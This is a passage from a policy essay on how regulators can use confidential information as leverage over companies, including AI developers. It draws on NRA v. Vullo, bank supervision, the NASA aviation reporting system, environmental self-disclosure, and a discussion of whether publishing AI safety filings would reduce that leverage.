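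The NRA's central allegation concerns a private meeting in early 2018 between Vullo and executives of Lloyd's of London, an insurance market whose members underwrite policies in groups called syndicates. The ABA Journal reported that, according to the NRA, Vullo raised various violations, including technical ones that were common in the market and unrelated to the NRA. She allegedly said she would be less interested in pursuing them if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Carrier Management (2024) adds that she allegedly promised to focus on syndicates with ties to the NRA and "ignore other syndicates writing similar policies."

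Suppose, with invented numbers, that DFS could fine an insurer $10 million for the unrelated violations, and that the insurer earns $1 million from gun groups. If the chance of the fine is 50% when the insurer refuses and 5% when it agrees, refusing costs it an extra $4.5 million in expected fines, so it drops the gun groups. An official who did not know about the violations could not have offered leniency. The official also benefited from the violations being common. When most companies in a market break a technical rule, an official can punish almost any of them and truthfully say that the law allows it.

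Lloyd's cut its ties with the NRA. Lloyd's, Lockton and Chubb also signed consent decrees in which they agreed to pay penalties and end the NRA programs, according to a case summary by Midpage. DFS had meanwhile sent letters urging the insurers and banks it regulated to consider the "reputation risk" of dealing with gun groups.

The NRA sued, and in May 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that its complaint described a violation of the First Amendment. Vullo could criticize the NRA and punish real violations of insurance law, but could not use those powers to make other companies punish the NRA for its views. JURIST's *SCOTUS unanimously backs NRA on First Amendment ruling* (2024) explains that the Court did not distinguish between a threat and an inducement in judging her alleged offer. A regulator's offer to overlook violations can therefore be unconstitutional coercion even when the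 violations are real.

The ruling protects speech, however, and many demands an official might make of an AI developer have no clear connection to speech. It would probably not apply if a regulator offered to overlook a late incident report in exchange for a delayed launch. Offering a cloud company the same leniency for dropping a developer that had criticized the government would be much closer to the facts of *Vullo*.

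The Court did not decide whether Vullo had made the offer. Because she had asked for dismissal before trial, the justices had to assume that the NRA's account was true. The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) noted that the NRA would now have to support that account with evidence.

It never got the chance to do so against Vullo. In July 2025, the Second Circuit's *NRA v. Vullo Opinion* (2025) gave her qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. The judges cited the "markedly attenuated link" between enforcing the law against an insurer and suppressing its customer's speech, according to Mealey's *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program* (2025). On February 23, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case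 again, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Supreme Court Won't Review NRA's Qualified Immunity Case*.

*The Supreme Court's Free Speech Warning in NRA Case Matters Now*, an opinion article in Bloomberg Government, criticized the appeals court for not seriously engaging with the 2024 decision. An official who made the same offer today would have a weaker claim to immunity, because that decision is now established law. But someone would still have to sue. The NRA sued over the pressure on Lloyd's, while Lloyd's itself settled with its regulator.

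### What a bank may not say about itself

Bank examiners can apply pressure more quietly, through confidential ratings. They grade each US bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, then give it an overall grade, known as its CAMELS rating. The ratings and the examiners' reports are "confidential supervisory information," which federal rules treat as the supervising agency's property even when the bank has copies. A bank can show them to its directors and, under certain conditions, to its outside lawyers and auditors. If it gives them to a journalist without the agency's permission, it risks penalties and possibly prosecution.

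The usual justification for keeping bank ratings confidential is that a bad rating could cause a run. Depositors who heard that their bank had been downgraded from 2 to 4 might withdraw their money and bring down a bank that could have recovered. The agency can still decide to publish. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve released the bank's ratings and examination findings, which the bank could not lawfully have released on its own a month earlier.

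A low rating can block a merger, keep a bank out of new lines of business and raise its deposit insurance premiums, so it works as a sanction without any public order. If a bank suspects that an examiner lowered its management grade because the bank kept an unpopular customer, it cannot tell its shareholders or the press. It can appeal, but normally within the agency that issued the grade, and the same examiners may return the following year.

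AI developers are mostly freer than banks to disclose such information. California's SB 53 lets the state withhold a developer's filing from the public but does not stop the developer from publishing it. The closest parallel to a bank rating is a result on the NSA's classified benchmark. A developer that disclosed the details because it thought its model had been graded unfairly could face criminal charges.

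In one documented case, bank supervisors used confidential information to bargain. Around 2010, officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) wanted three banks to stop making refund anticipation loans, expensive short-term loans against a customer's expected tax refund, but the agency never issued a general rule against them. In a 2016 report, the FDIC's inspector general found that officials had relied on "strong moral suasion," that an FDIC attorney had made abusive threats, and that lowered ratings had restricted the banks' other business. Officials also gave one bank nonpublic information about another to weaken its negotiating position.

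The FDIC had a real safety concern, since the tax authorities had stopped giving lenders a signal that helped predict whether a refund would arrive. But the last finding closely resembles the cross-company view described earlier, because the FDIC knew something about two competitors and told one of them only what helped the agency. The public learned of this about five years later, from an official with the power to read the agency's files.

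### The dispute over debanking

"Debanking" means closing or refusing accounts because of a customer's politics, religion or lawful but unpopular business. Banks also do this for their own reasons, so the dispute is over how much of it supervisors caused.

The strongest evidence against the supervisors comes from their own letters. In 2022 and 2023, the FDIC sent private letters asking a number of banks to pause or not expand their cryptocurrency activities. The letters became public after a lawsuit backed by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The FDIC released many more documents in February 2025. Travis Hill, then the agency's acting chairman, said that banks' requests to work with the technology had been "almost universally met with resistance."

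Most of those letters, however, concerned products that the banks themselves wanted to offer, such as letting customers trade bitcoin, so they are weaker evidence that officials ordered banks to close crypto companies' accounts. In January 2023 the banking agencies said publicly that they neither prohibited nor discouraged banks from serving any particular type of customer. The agencies also had reason to be cautious, because the exchange FTX had just collapsed and two banks with many crypto customers failed that March. Money-laundering rules could also explain some closures. A bank that reports a customer's suspicious transactions is not allowed to tell the customer, so a customer whose account is then closed without a stated reason may suspect a political motive.

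Secrecy makes the dispute hard to settle, because a bank cannot publish the letter that would prove regulators pressured it. It also lets a bank that was under no pressure tell an angry customer that its regulators made it close the account.

In 2025 federal regulators moved to end examinations of banks for reputation risk, the part of supervision that critics most disliked. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, stopped these examinations in March, and the Federal Reserve announced the same change in June. DFS had used the concept of reputation risk in its letters about the NRA, and it is vague enough to cover almost any customer who might attract criticism. In October the OCC and the FDIC proposed a rule to stop their examiners from penalizing banks over reputation risk or pressing them to drop customers because of the customers' political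 or religious views.

President Trump's order of August 7, 2025 went further and directed regulators to find and punish banks that had engaged in "politicized or unlawful debanking." The OCC then said it would consider such conduct when banks applied for licenses. Supporters can fairly call this a remedy for past discrimination, but it also means that a bank must still choose its customers with its supervisor's approval in mind, though the customers at issue have changed. Supervisors lost a pretext for pressure when one vague standard was removed, but they still have the same files and the same power over licenses.

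### Do banks with political influence face less enforcement?

Individual stories cannot show how common favoritism is. *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (Lambert, 2019) compared US commercial and savings banks that lobbied the federal government with banks that did not. Regulators were 44.7% less likely to begin an enforcement action against a bank that lobbied, which implies about 55 actions against banks that lobbied for every 100 against a similar group that did not.

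Banks that lobby differ from other banks in size and in many other ways, so a simple comparison could mislead. Lambert tried to correct for this with instrumental variables, a method that uses differences in lobbying that should be unrelated to how well a bank behaves. The banks that lobbied were riskier and performed worse than the others, which fits favoritism better than the possibility that lobbying helps honest banks explain themselves to regulators.

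The correction is reliable only if its assumption holds, and lobbying is a rough measure of political connections. The study also counts only the actions regulators took. It cannot count violations they knew about and ignored, so it does not show whether secret examination files made leniency easier. There are still too few AI developers and enforcement actions for a similar study of AI.

A more direct accusation concerns Bill Pulte, who directed the Federal Housing Finance Agency, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In 2025 Pulte sent prosecutors allegations of mortgage fraud against several of President Trump's opponents, and publicized the one against Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, who denied it. When Pulte became acting director of national intelligence, two senior Democrats wrote that this record showed "a willingness to misuse your position, including your access to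 sensitive information," according to Sen. Mark Warner's office in *Warner, Himes Warn Acting DNI Pulte Against Illegal or Reckless Actions* (2026). The accusation comes from political opponents, and Pulte's targets were individuals rather than regulated companies. But if the accusation is correct, publicity did as much damage as any prosecution.

### Why governments tolerate leaks

Leaking confidential information is often a crime but is rarely prosecuted, so an official's threat to leak may be less risky than it seems. In *The Leaky Leviathan*, Pozen (2013) found that the United States had prosecuted only about a dozen people for leaks to the media in the 96 years after the Espionage Act was passed. Prosecutions have become more frequent since then, but they remain rare compared with the number of leaks.

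Leakers are rarely punished, and the standard explanation is that they are hard to catch. Pozen thinks senior officials also benefit from leaving most of them alone. An administration often wants to release information without admitting it, and Pozen calls such a release a "plant." Many other disclosures are "pleaks," which the official had some authority but not clear permission to make. If the government punished every unauthorized leak, readers would know that any unpunished disclosure was a plant, which would make plants much less useful. Tolerating leaks also keeps the press and Congress better disposed toward a secretive government and helps information move between agencies. Officials who go too far are more likely to lose access or their colleagues' trust than to be prosecuted.

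Sagar (2013), in *Creaky Leviathan*, doubts that the permissiveness is so deliberate. Experienced observers can often identify a plant by asking whom it helps, so tolerating damaging leaks does little to disguise plants. If the Justice Department routinely subpoenaed American reporters, leakers could take their material to publishers abroad, as Edward Snowden did. Presidents who pursue leakers also suffer politically. Sagar also questions whether plants break the law, since senior officials may have authority to declassify what they disclose.

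Both accounts accept that an official who leaks will probably go unpunished, and this matters more to an AI company than where they disagree. But Pozen's theory concerns the government's own secrets, not those in a developer's filing. Officials have no general authority to release a company's trade secrets, and the company has a strong reason to demand an investigation. Threatening to leak is also difficult in practice, because the official has to make the company understand who is threatening it without leaving anything that could later prove the threat. This might be possible in a private phone call but not in a written demand.

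Results from the government's own tests are easier to use because senior officials may be able to declassify them and the developer may not know exactly what they contain.

### The reports about Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos is the most obvious place to look for strategic AI leaks, because several disclosures about secret government work with the model reached the press in 2026. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two sources who said the National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview even though the Pentagon, which oversees the agency, had called Anthropic a supply chain risk. Later that month, according to Claw Times, Bloomberg reported that NSA officials testing the model on widely used software were "impressed by its speed and efficiency." Bloomberg's sources were a US official and another person familiar with the matter.

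On June 11, the day before Commerce imposed its export controls, Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours." He cited General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and US Cyber Command, as his source. Warner made the remark at an open session of the Senate Banking Committee, although Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* placed it at an Intelligence Committee hearing. Rudd was not among the witnesses listed on the page for the Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026).

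The Economist quoted Warner, and social media users presented the quotation as the NSA's confirmation of a breach. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said it would be a mistake to read the claim literally and regretted not adding caveats, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

The claim that Mythos broke into nearly every classified system rests on one senator's account of what a general said. On June 23 an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a narrower account. Finley (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, reported that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the tests together. Mythos found certain weaknesses within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

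Warner's motive is the easiest to establish, because the senator stated it. Warner was arguing that the government should require testing before release instead of relying on companies to volunteer. The blog Virtual Uncle quotes a longer version of the remark, which includes the words "thank God it was Anthropic," in *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America*. Sen. Mark Warner's office had also published a February statement, *Warner Raises Alarm Over Defense Dept Pressure on Anthropic* (2026), in which Warner accused the Pentagon of trying to "bully" the company. It would be odd for Warner to then disclose the test to hurt Anthropic.

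The unnamed sources' motives are unknown. Sagar advises asking whom a disclosure helps, and the answer differs for each source. The April stories made the Pentagon look inconsistent and the model look useful. The June official may have wanted to reassure people that classified networks were safe, or to correct an exaggeration that made the NSA look careless.

TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* (2026) suggested that the test results explained the export controls. The results may have added to officials' alarm, but Rudd had told Warner about them before the hearing, so the administration could act on them without Warner making them public. A frightening public claim could have made the controls easier to defend afterward. But there is no public evidence that anyone planned this, or that an official threatened Anthropic with disclosure to win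 a concession, so the reports are not known to involve a strategic leak.

They do show how a company could suffer from one. Anthropic declined to comment on the tests. If it knew the viral version was wrong, it may have been unable to say so without revealing classified results. For almost two weeks, that exaggerated version was the only detailed public claim about the results.

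## How fear of enforcement changes what companies report

A company that expects officials to use its filings against it can protect itself by putting less in them. It might describe an incident vaguely, leave out a doubtful result, or decide not to run a test. A government that used confidential safety information to bargain could therefore receive less of it and miss real dangers. Economists first studied this problem in centrally planned economies, and aviation and environmental regulators have dealt with it for decades. There is much less evidence about AI developers.

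### The ratchet effect

Planners often base next year's target partly on this year's results. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) analyzed the resulting tradeoff for a factory that earns a larger reward for doing well now but faces a harder target later.

Suppose a factory can make 120 machines a year, but the planner thinks it can make only 100 and sets that as the first year's target. The planner pays a bonus of $1,000 for each machine above the target. Each machine above 100 costs the factory $400 in extra effort. The second year's target equals the first year's output, and the factory has to meet it. The arrangement ends after the second year.

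| Factory's choice | Gain in year 1 | Gain in year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make 120 in both years | $12,000 | −$8,000 | $4,000 |
| Make 100, then 120 | $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 |

The factory gains three times as much by hiding how much it can make. If the planner could convincingly promise to leave the target at 100, the factory would make 120 machines in both years and gain $24,000. Without that promise, the planner would have to raise the first-year bonus above $1,400 to get full output from the start.

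Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, studied a planner who cannot make such a promise, a case they considered more realistic. In their model, a productive firm earns more when the planner thinks it is probably unproductive, so it has a reason to hide its productivity. To learn the truth, the planner may have to offer terms that would be too generous if the two sides dealt with each other only once.

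Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, also found a substantial ratchet effect in experiments with firms and workers, but competition in the labor market nearly eliminated it. Developers that want to sell in the United States lack this protection, because they cannot switch to a different federal government the way a worker can leave an employer who punishes good performance. Evidence from real companies is harder to interpret, because earlier statistical tests could detect the effect where none existed, as Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020) showed in *The Ratchet Effect*.

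### How thoroughly to test a model

Good safety results could become the minimum that officials expect from a developer's later models. If a developer reports that its safeguards stop 99% of harmful requests, officials may expect at least 99% from its next model, which may be harder to protect. Evidence of a dangerous capability can also lead to tougher demands later.

In another invented example, thorough tests of a model cost a developer $10 million more than basic tests but reduce its expected losses from accidents by $40 million. The thorough tests have a 30% chance of revealing a dangerous capability that the basic tests would miss. The developer must report whatever it finds, and an agency that learns of the capability will impose costly demands on the developer's next model. The table shows the developer's expected gain or loss, compared with running basic tests and facing no demands.

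| What the agency does | Basic tests | Thorough tests |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on the developer's reports and makes demands costing $150 million | $0 | −$15 million |
| Relies on the developer's reports but limits its demands to $50 million | $0 | +$15 million |
| Makes demands costing $150 million, and has a 50% chance of finding a missed capability itself | −$22.5 million | −$15 million |

In the first case, the developer chooses the basic tests even though the thorough ones would be well worth running if the agency made no demands. The agency can change this by asking for less, if the developer believes the agency will keep its word. It can also do its own testing, which makes ignorance worse for the developer and requires no promise. A developer that cares about safety for its own sake would accept larger demands before cutting back on testing.

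### Why pilots report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning everyone else.

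The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which makes and enforces aviation rules, started a reporting program in 1975. It promised not to discipline people over most incidents they reported. But Reynard, who later directed the program's successor at NASA, recalls in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that people in aviation had "misgivings" about giving sensitive information to the agency that could punish them.

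Part of this distrust came from an earlier FAA study of near collisions. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) reports that aviation groups believed the agency had manipulated or omitted data they helped collect. Most of these groups opposed the 1975 program. The FAA then asked NASA, which has no power over pilots' licenses, to collect and analyze the reports, and NASA began on April 15, 1976. The FAA had offered immunity before NASA was involved, but that promise was not enough because pilots also wanted someone other than their regulator to hold the reports.

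The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes two protections. First, the FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, to take enforcement action. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares what it has learned. Second, if the FAA discovers a violation in some other way, it may record the violation but will not impose a fine or suspend the person's license if they meet four conditions:

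- The violation was not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned about it.

Reports about crimes and accidents get neither protection, and NASA forwards them to the authorities with names included. Reynard considers the first protection essential but thinks a reporting system might succeed without the second.

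The second protection was originally much broader, because one report shielded everyone involved in an incident. In 1979 FAA Administrator Langhorne Bond tried to abolish it. Bond told Congress that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that immunity had blocked another 116, about one case in four. At least one airline had given pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have broken a rule.

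Representative John Burton replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not, or could not, check with NASA within the 45-day limit. The eventual compromise protected only the person who filed the report. The FAA regained some of its power to punish violations, and pilots and controllers still had a reason to report.

### Report volume and honesty

At the 1979 hearing, industry witnesses said that reports had risen about tenfold when NASA took over. They also described an earlier FAA program for reporting near collisions, which collapsed after the agency withdrew immunity. Both examples suggest that immunity matters a great deal, but the witnesses were trying to save the immunity rule. NASA's arrival also brought other changes, including support from aviation groups that had opposed the FAA's program.

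*NASA aviation safety reporting system*, a summary of the system's first quarter of operations, counted 1,464 reports. Reporting has grown greatly since then, according to later figures in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

| Period | Reports |
|---|---|
| First quarter of operations, 1976 | 1,464 |
| 2014 | 90,100 |
| 2019 | 107,879 |
| 2020 | 65,656 |
| 2023 | 106,087 |

The pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic in 2020, leaving less to report, so the 39% fall in reports that year does not mean that pilots became less honest. The long-term growth is just as hard to interpret, since NASA now accepts electronic reports and copies from other reporting programs. Charles Billings, who ran the system, thought that counting incidents was largely a waste of time. *Incident reporting and patient safety* explains that he thought so because reports capture only an unknown fraction of what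 happens.

The same problem affects smaller programs. In its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), the air charter safety group ACSF recorded a fall from 210 reports in January to 146 in June. It suggested that safety might have improved or that people might be reporting less.

The content of the reports is better evidence of honesty. Reynard found that people described and admitted human error in more than 70% of reports. But some of those errors were other people's. Bond said in 1979 that an observer or third party had reported six in ten of the incidents involving human error. People also file for reasons other than fear of punishment. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, says about 42% of reports have nothing to do with broken rules.

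Honest reporting does not guarantee better safety. *Duties of Candour in Healthcare* notes that reviews have consistently found little evidence that existing incident reporting systems made patients safer. But reports to NASA have led to specific fixes. For example, after two pilots reported that controllers near Las Vegas had directed them toward high ground at an unsafe altitude, NASA alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures.

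This system would be hard to copy for AI companies. NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands, but removing the name from a report about a frontier model would do little to hide which company sent it, because only a few build such models. The reporters would also differ, since a pilot who reports a mistake is an individual who could lose a license and who will be aboard if the same mistake causes a crash. The closest equivalent in AI would be a channel through which a developer's employees could report problems without speaking for the company.

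### When enforcement increases disclosure

Environmental regulation provides evidence that the threat of enforcement can make companies disclose more. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, a company that finds its own violation, reports it promptly and fixes it can avoid most or all of the punitive part of a fine. It may still have to pay the amount it saved by breaking the rule.

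Short and Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) examined which facilities used this policy. Facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement measures against them. They were also more likely to report if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. A company has little reason to confess if it is unlikely to be caught or if confessing won't reduce its punishment.

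In *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (2007), Stafford examined disclosures and inspections at US facilities that handle hazardous waste. Facilities that regulators inspected often were more likely to disclose violations, and those that disclosed were less likely to face an inspection later. The reduction was larger for facilities with poor records. Stafford pointed out that this gives companies a reason to disclose strategically. For example, a facility might report a paperwork error in the hope that inspectors would not visit and find a leaking tank.

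A later study by Toffel and Short, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), was more reassuring. Facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves then improved their compliance and environmental performance, which suggests that regulators were generally right to inspect them less.

None of these studies was an experiment, and researchers cannot count violations that companies hid. An inspection may also lead to more disclosures simply because it shows managers where to look. But the results fit the third case in the testing example, in which the developer tests more because the agency might find the danger anyway. They also suggest that fear of enforcement reduces candor most when a regulator depends on a company's own reports and punishes violations the company confesses as harshly as those the regulator discovers.

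### What is known about AI developers

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries. They concluded that a system meant to help people learn from incidents often needs the opposite design from one meant to hold companies accountable. For example, companies might not report voluntarily to a regulator that could fine them. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need separate systems for the two goals. Evidence from other industries supports the prediction that fear of fines discourages reporting well, but it does not show that AI developers have become less candid.

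There are a few documented or alleged cases of AI developers providing too little information, and other explanations are possible for each of them.

| Behavior | Status | Possible reasons other than fear of government leverage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gave California investigators mainly public material and redacted messages | Alleged in the state's lawsuit | Legal privilege, cost, private lawsuits |
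| OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the EU documents that its AI Office found insufficient | Reported in the press | Trade secrets, disagreement about what the law covers |
| OpenAI did not publish risk assessments it had promised for its Astra models | Alleged by a watchdog group | Haste, rivals, bad publicity |
| Developers test less, or avoid writing results down, to have less to report | Predicted | Cost, private lawsuits |

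Of these behaviors, skipping a test to avoid reporting the result would do the most damage and be the hardest to detect. Arnold and Llerena saw this risk in California's law, but no developer is publicly known to have done this. Short filings may also reflect how little the law requires, so a developer that sends California a four-line incident report may be complying with the law rather than hiding something.

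The clearest account of lawyers slowing disclosure comes from the 2025 lapse of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Companies had lost protection from both lawsuits and regulators, so the episode does not show which they feared more.

Private lawsuits could discourage AI companies from keeping written records even if no official misused a filing. If a model helped someone attack a hospital, the victims' lawyers could ask a court to order the developer to hand over its test results. A document showing that the company knew of the danger could cost it far more than a fine under California's AI law. Forbidding regulators to use the document would not reduce this risk.

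In 2024 OpenAI required departing employees to sign broad nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements or give up equity they had already earned, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. The agreements would have barred them for life from criticizing the company, even using only public facts. OpenAI apologized and promised to remove the terms from future contracts. The agreements were an attempt to limit what people could reveal about a developer, but they mainly targeted public criticism and came well before the government's actions against Anthropic in 2026.

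Federal law gives only limited protection to employees who think their company's filing is misleading. LawAI explains that employees can disclose trade secrets to officials in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who knew that a filing left out a serious but legal risk might not be protected.

Events in 2026 also provide some evidence against a chilling effect. Anthropic kept briefing officials after the Pentagon's designation and promised to report more after the export controls. OpenAI discussed GPT-5.6 with officials while those controls were in force, and later admitted damaging facts to California investigators. Government pressure evidently did not stop these companies from sharing information, and probably led them to share more.

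A developer can share more with officials while being less frank. It might give them early access to a model, as Anthropic promised, but have its lawyers remove every doubtful judgment from the written risk assessment. Early access partly makes up for this because officials can run their own tests, though the tests would not show what the company's managers knew or which safety procedures they had ignored.

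Developers also have less reason than pilots to trust the body that collects their information. Neither CAISI nor NASA can punish those who report to it, but CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the export controls on Anthropic. NASA is independent of the FAA, which has agreed not to ask NASA who filed a report.

CAISI could partly measure how candid developers are by comparing their reports with its own tests of the same models. Suppose developers had reported 90% of the dangerous capabilities that CAISI found before June 2026, but only 60% of those it found afterward. The drop would suggest that they had become less thorough or less frank, although newer models might also be harder to test. With so few developers to compare, CAISI might need years to detect a small change. Outsiders will not be able to detect any change, even a large one, if CAISI keeps the results confidential.

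## Which kinds of leverage publication would remove

Publishing companies' confidential safety information would block some of the five routes from information to leverage but do little about the others. Publication is the obvious remedy if a government gains bargaining power by knowing something the public does not. Companies might then report less candidly, but the routes it leaves open are a more basic problem.

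### The nine cases compared

The last column of this table estimates what would have happened if the information had been public from the start.

| Case | What the government knew and the public did not | Power behind it | Demand | Would publication have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act reports | Test results, training plans, computing clusters | Priority orders and allocation | None known | No known outcome to change |
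| Pentagon and Anthropic | Contract talks, but no safety filing that it used | Contracts and supply chain designation | Drop two limits on military use | No |
| Export controls on Fable and Mythos | Amazon's report, early test results | Export licenses | Withdraw the models; later, closer cooperation | Perhaps, because experts could have challenged Amazon's report sooner |
| GPT-5.6 and the secret framework | OpenAI's plans and results before launch | Export controls, as an implied threat | Limit the launch to approved partners | Probably not |
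| California and New York filings | Internal risk summaries; OpenAI's admissions to investigators | Fines, subpoenas and lawsuits | Hand over documents | No |
| European AI Office | Model reports and replies from over 30 companies | Fines and recalls | Explain safety practices | No known concession to change |
| Cyber threat sharing | Software flaws and details of attacks | Regulation, though the law forbids this use | None known | No known outcome to change |
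| Insurance and bank supervision | Violations, ratings and rivals' affairs | Fines, ratings and licenses | Drop gun groups (alleged); stop tax refund loans | Perhaps for the loans |
| Aviation and environmental reporting | Pilots' errors and companies' own violations | License suspensions and fines | Correct the problem | Probably, by discouraging reports |

Every agency that made, or allegedly made, a demand could already hurt a company that refused, or could rely on another agency to do so. There is no evidence that a developer's confidential safety filing decided any of the AI disputes. The dispute over GPT-5.6 comes closest, because OpenAI's advance notice let officials ask for limits before the launch. But OpenAI published its main comparison with Anthropic's Mythos on the day the preview began, and the limits stayed in place for another 13 days.

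A rule that published only companies' own filings would miss information from other sources. Anthropic's trouble in June began with a report from Amazon, and bank examiners collect much of what they know themselves. Among the demands, the European Commission's questions closely matched the danger, while the Pentagon's demand had nothing to do with a safety filing.

### What publication does to each route

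Once a document is public, no one can threaten to leak it. If the law allows redactions, the threat remains for the redacted parts, which are often the ones that would do the most damage if leaked.

Publication also lets companies make comparisons only the agency could make before. In the earlier example of developers A, B and C, the most the agency could obtain would fall from $1 billion to $750 million. But this works only if the results are comparable, and developers mostly choose their own tests. To give up its advantage, the agency would also have to publish the results of tests it ran on every model. Bommasani and colleagues also expect that if companies disclose their safety measures and outsiders verify them, a company that falls behind will attract scrutiny, giving competitors a reason to improve.

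Publication would do little to remove the leverage that comes from knowing when a company is vulnerable. Announcing launch dates months ahead would help a developer's rivals, and those dates are only part of what makes a company vulnerable. The rest is often already public. On June 30, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that both Anthropic and OpenAI had filed confidentially for stock market listings. Anyone who read the news could infer that a long shutdown would come at a bad time for either company.

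Evidence for a sanction is just as useful after publication, and more people can use it. A test result that once went only to the Commerce Department could reach state attorneys general, European regulators and customers' lawyers. California has already published some of what OpenAI told state investigators, in the complaint that began the state's lawsuit. Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting companies from liability for what they report, as some environmental and financial laws do. That would make filings less useful as evidence, whether or not they were public, but it could also protect a careless company.

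Publication makes it harder for a government to trade forbearance, because outsiders can see the violation and press for action, but it does not give anyone the power to act. For example, the Midas Project's two public accusations against OpenAI under California's SB 53 have led to no known fine. Bommasani and colleagues discuss the related criticism of "transparency washing," in which disclosure replaces real change.

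### The invented example with published filings

In the earlier example, a developer faced a possible sanction of $2 billion, and a confidential filing gave the government $1 billion of leverage. Now suppose the developer has to publish the same filing. The damaging test results still make a sanction 50% likely if the developer refuses the government's demand, but if it agrees, the outcome depends on outsiders.

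| | Confidential filing | Published, and outsiders press for action | Published, but outsiders have no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of sanction if the company refuses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of sanction if it agrees | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Difference × $2 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Expected loss from a threatened leak | $0.2 billion | none | none |
| Leverage | $1.0 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.8 billion |

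If outsiders press for action, the agency can no longer promise much leniency, and the government's leverage falls to what it had without a filing. If outsiders have no effect, publication removes only the threat of a leak. The Midas Project's experience suggests that outsiders currently have little effect in California.

Lower leverage does not necessarily make the developer better off. Suppose publication would cost it $0.5 billion, the same as a leak. Under secrecy, its expected loss would be $1.2 billion if it made the largest concession it rationally would, counting both the concession and the remaining 10% chance of a sanction. If it had to publish and outsiders pressed for action, its expected loss would be $1.5 billion. The government would take less from the developer, but the damage from publication and the greater risk of a sanction would outweigh the saving. A developer might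 therefore prefer confidential filings even if it expected officials to use them against it.

### The dispute over publishing safety information

Most advocates of public transparency are more worried about companies than about officials. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that they want developers to share test results, forecasts and other concrete information so that outside experts can check the companies' safety claims. Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should often favor disclosure to the public because governments have limited resources and because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice harm. They also describe how ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. If those forecasts had gone only to a regulator, the public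 would still have had to rely on the regulator to act.

Others would keep dangerous details confidential. If a method for getting a model to help with a cyberattack were published, criminals could use it the same day. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed sending evidence of dangerous capabilities to a central coordinator, which would pass important reports to people who could build defenses. Bommasani and colleagues take a position that would satisfy some people on both sides. They think developers can safely publish general facts about a risk, especially one that other models have already shown, but should give those who can fix a specific weakness time to do so before describing it in public.

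Developers' other main concern is trade secrets. A detailed account of a safety test can reveal how a company trained its model or what it plans to release next. Kolt and colleagues add that developers may not want to disclose information unless their competitors do the same, a problem that mandatory publication would solve. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* proposed requiring only the largest developers to disclose their safety practices, without detailed rules. Bommasani and colleagues argue that publishing what competitors already know does a company little harm, and that a government with good security can receive the rest at little risk.

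That last step overlooks informational leverage. Good security keeps out thieves but doesn't constrain officials who are allowed to read the file. The same compromise appears in the commitments that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. According to *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025), the companies agreed to be publicly transparent except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They would share the more detailed information with trusted actors, including their home governments. This is a sensible way to protect secrets, but it leaves governments holding the most damaging details. Kolt and colleagues do list misuse by "intended recipients" among the dangers of reporting, and they want the agencies that receive reports to be independent enough to act impartially.

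### Summaries and delayed release

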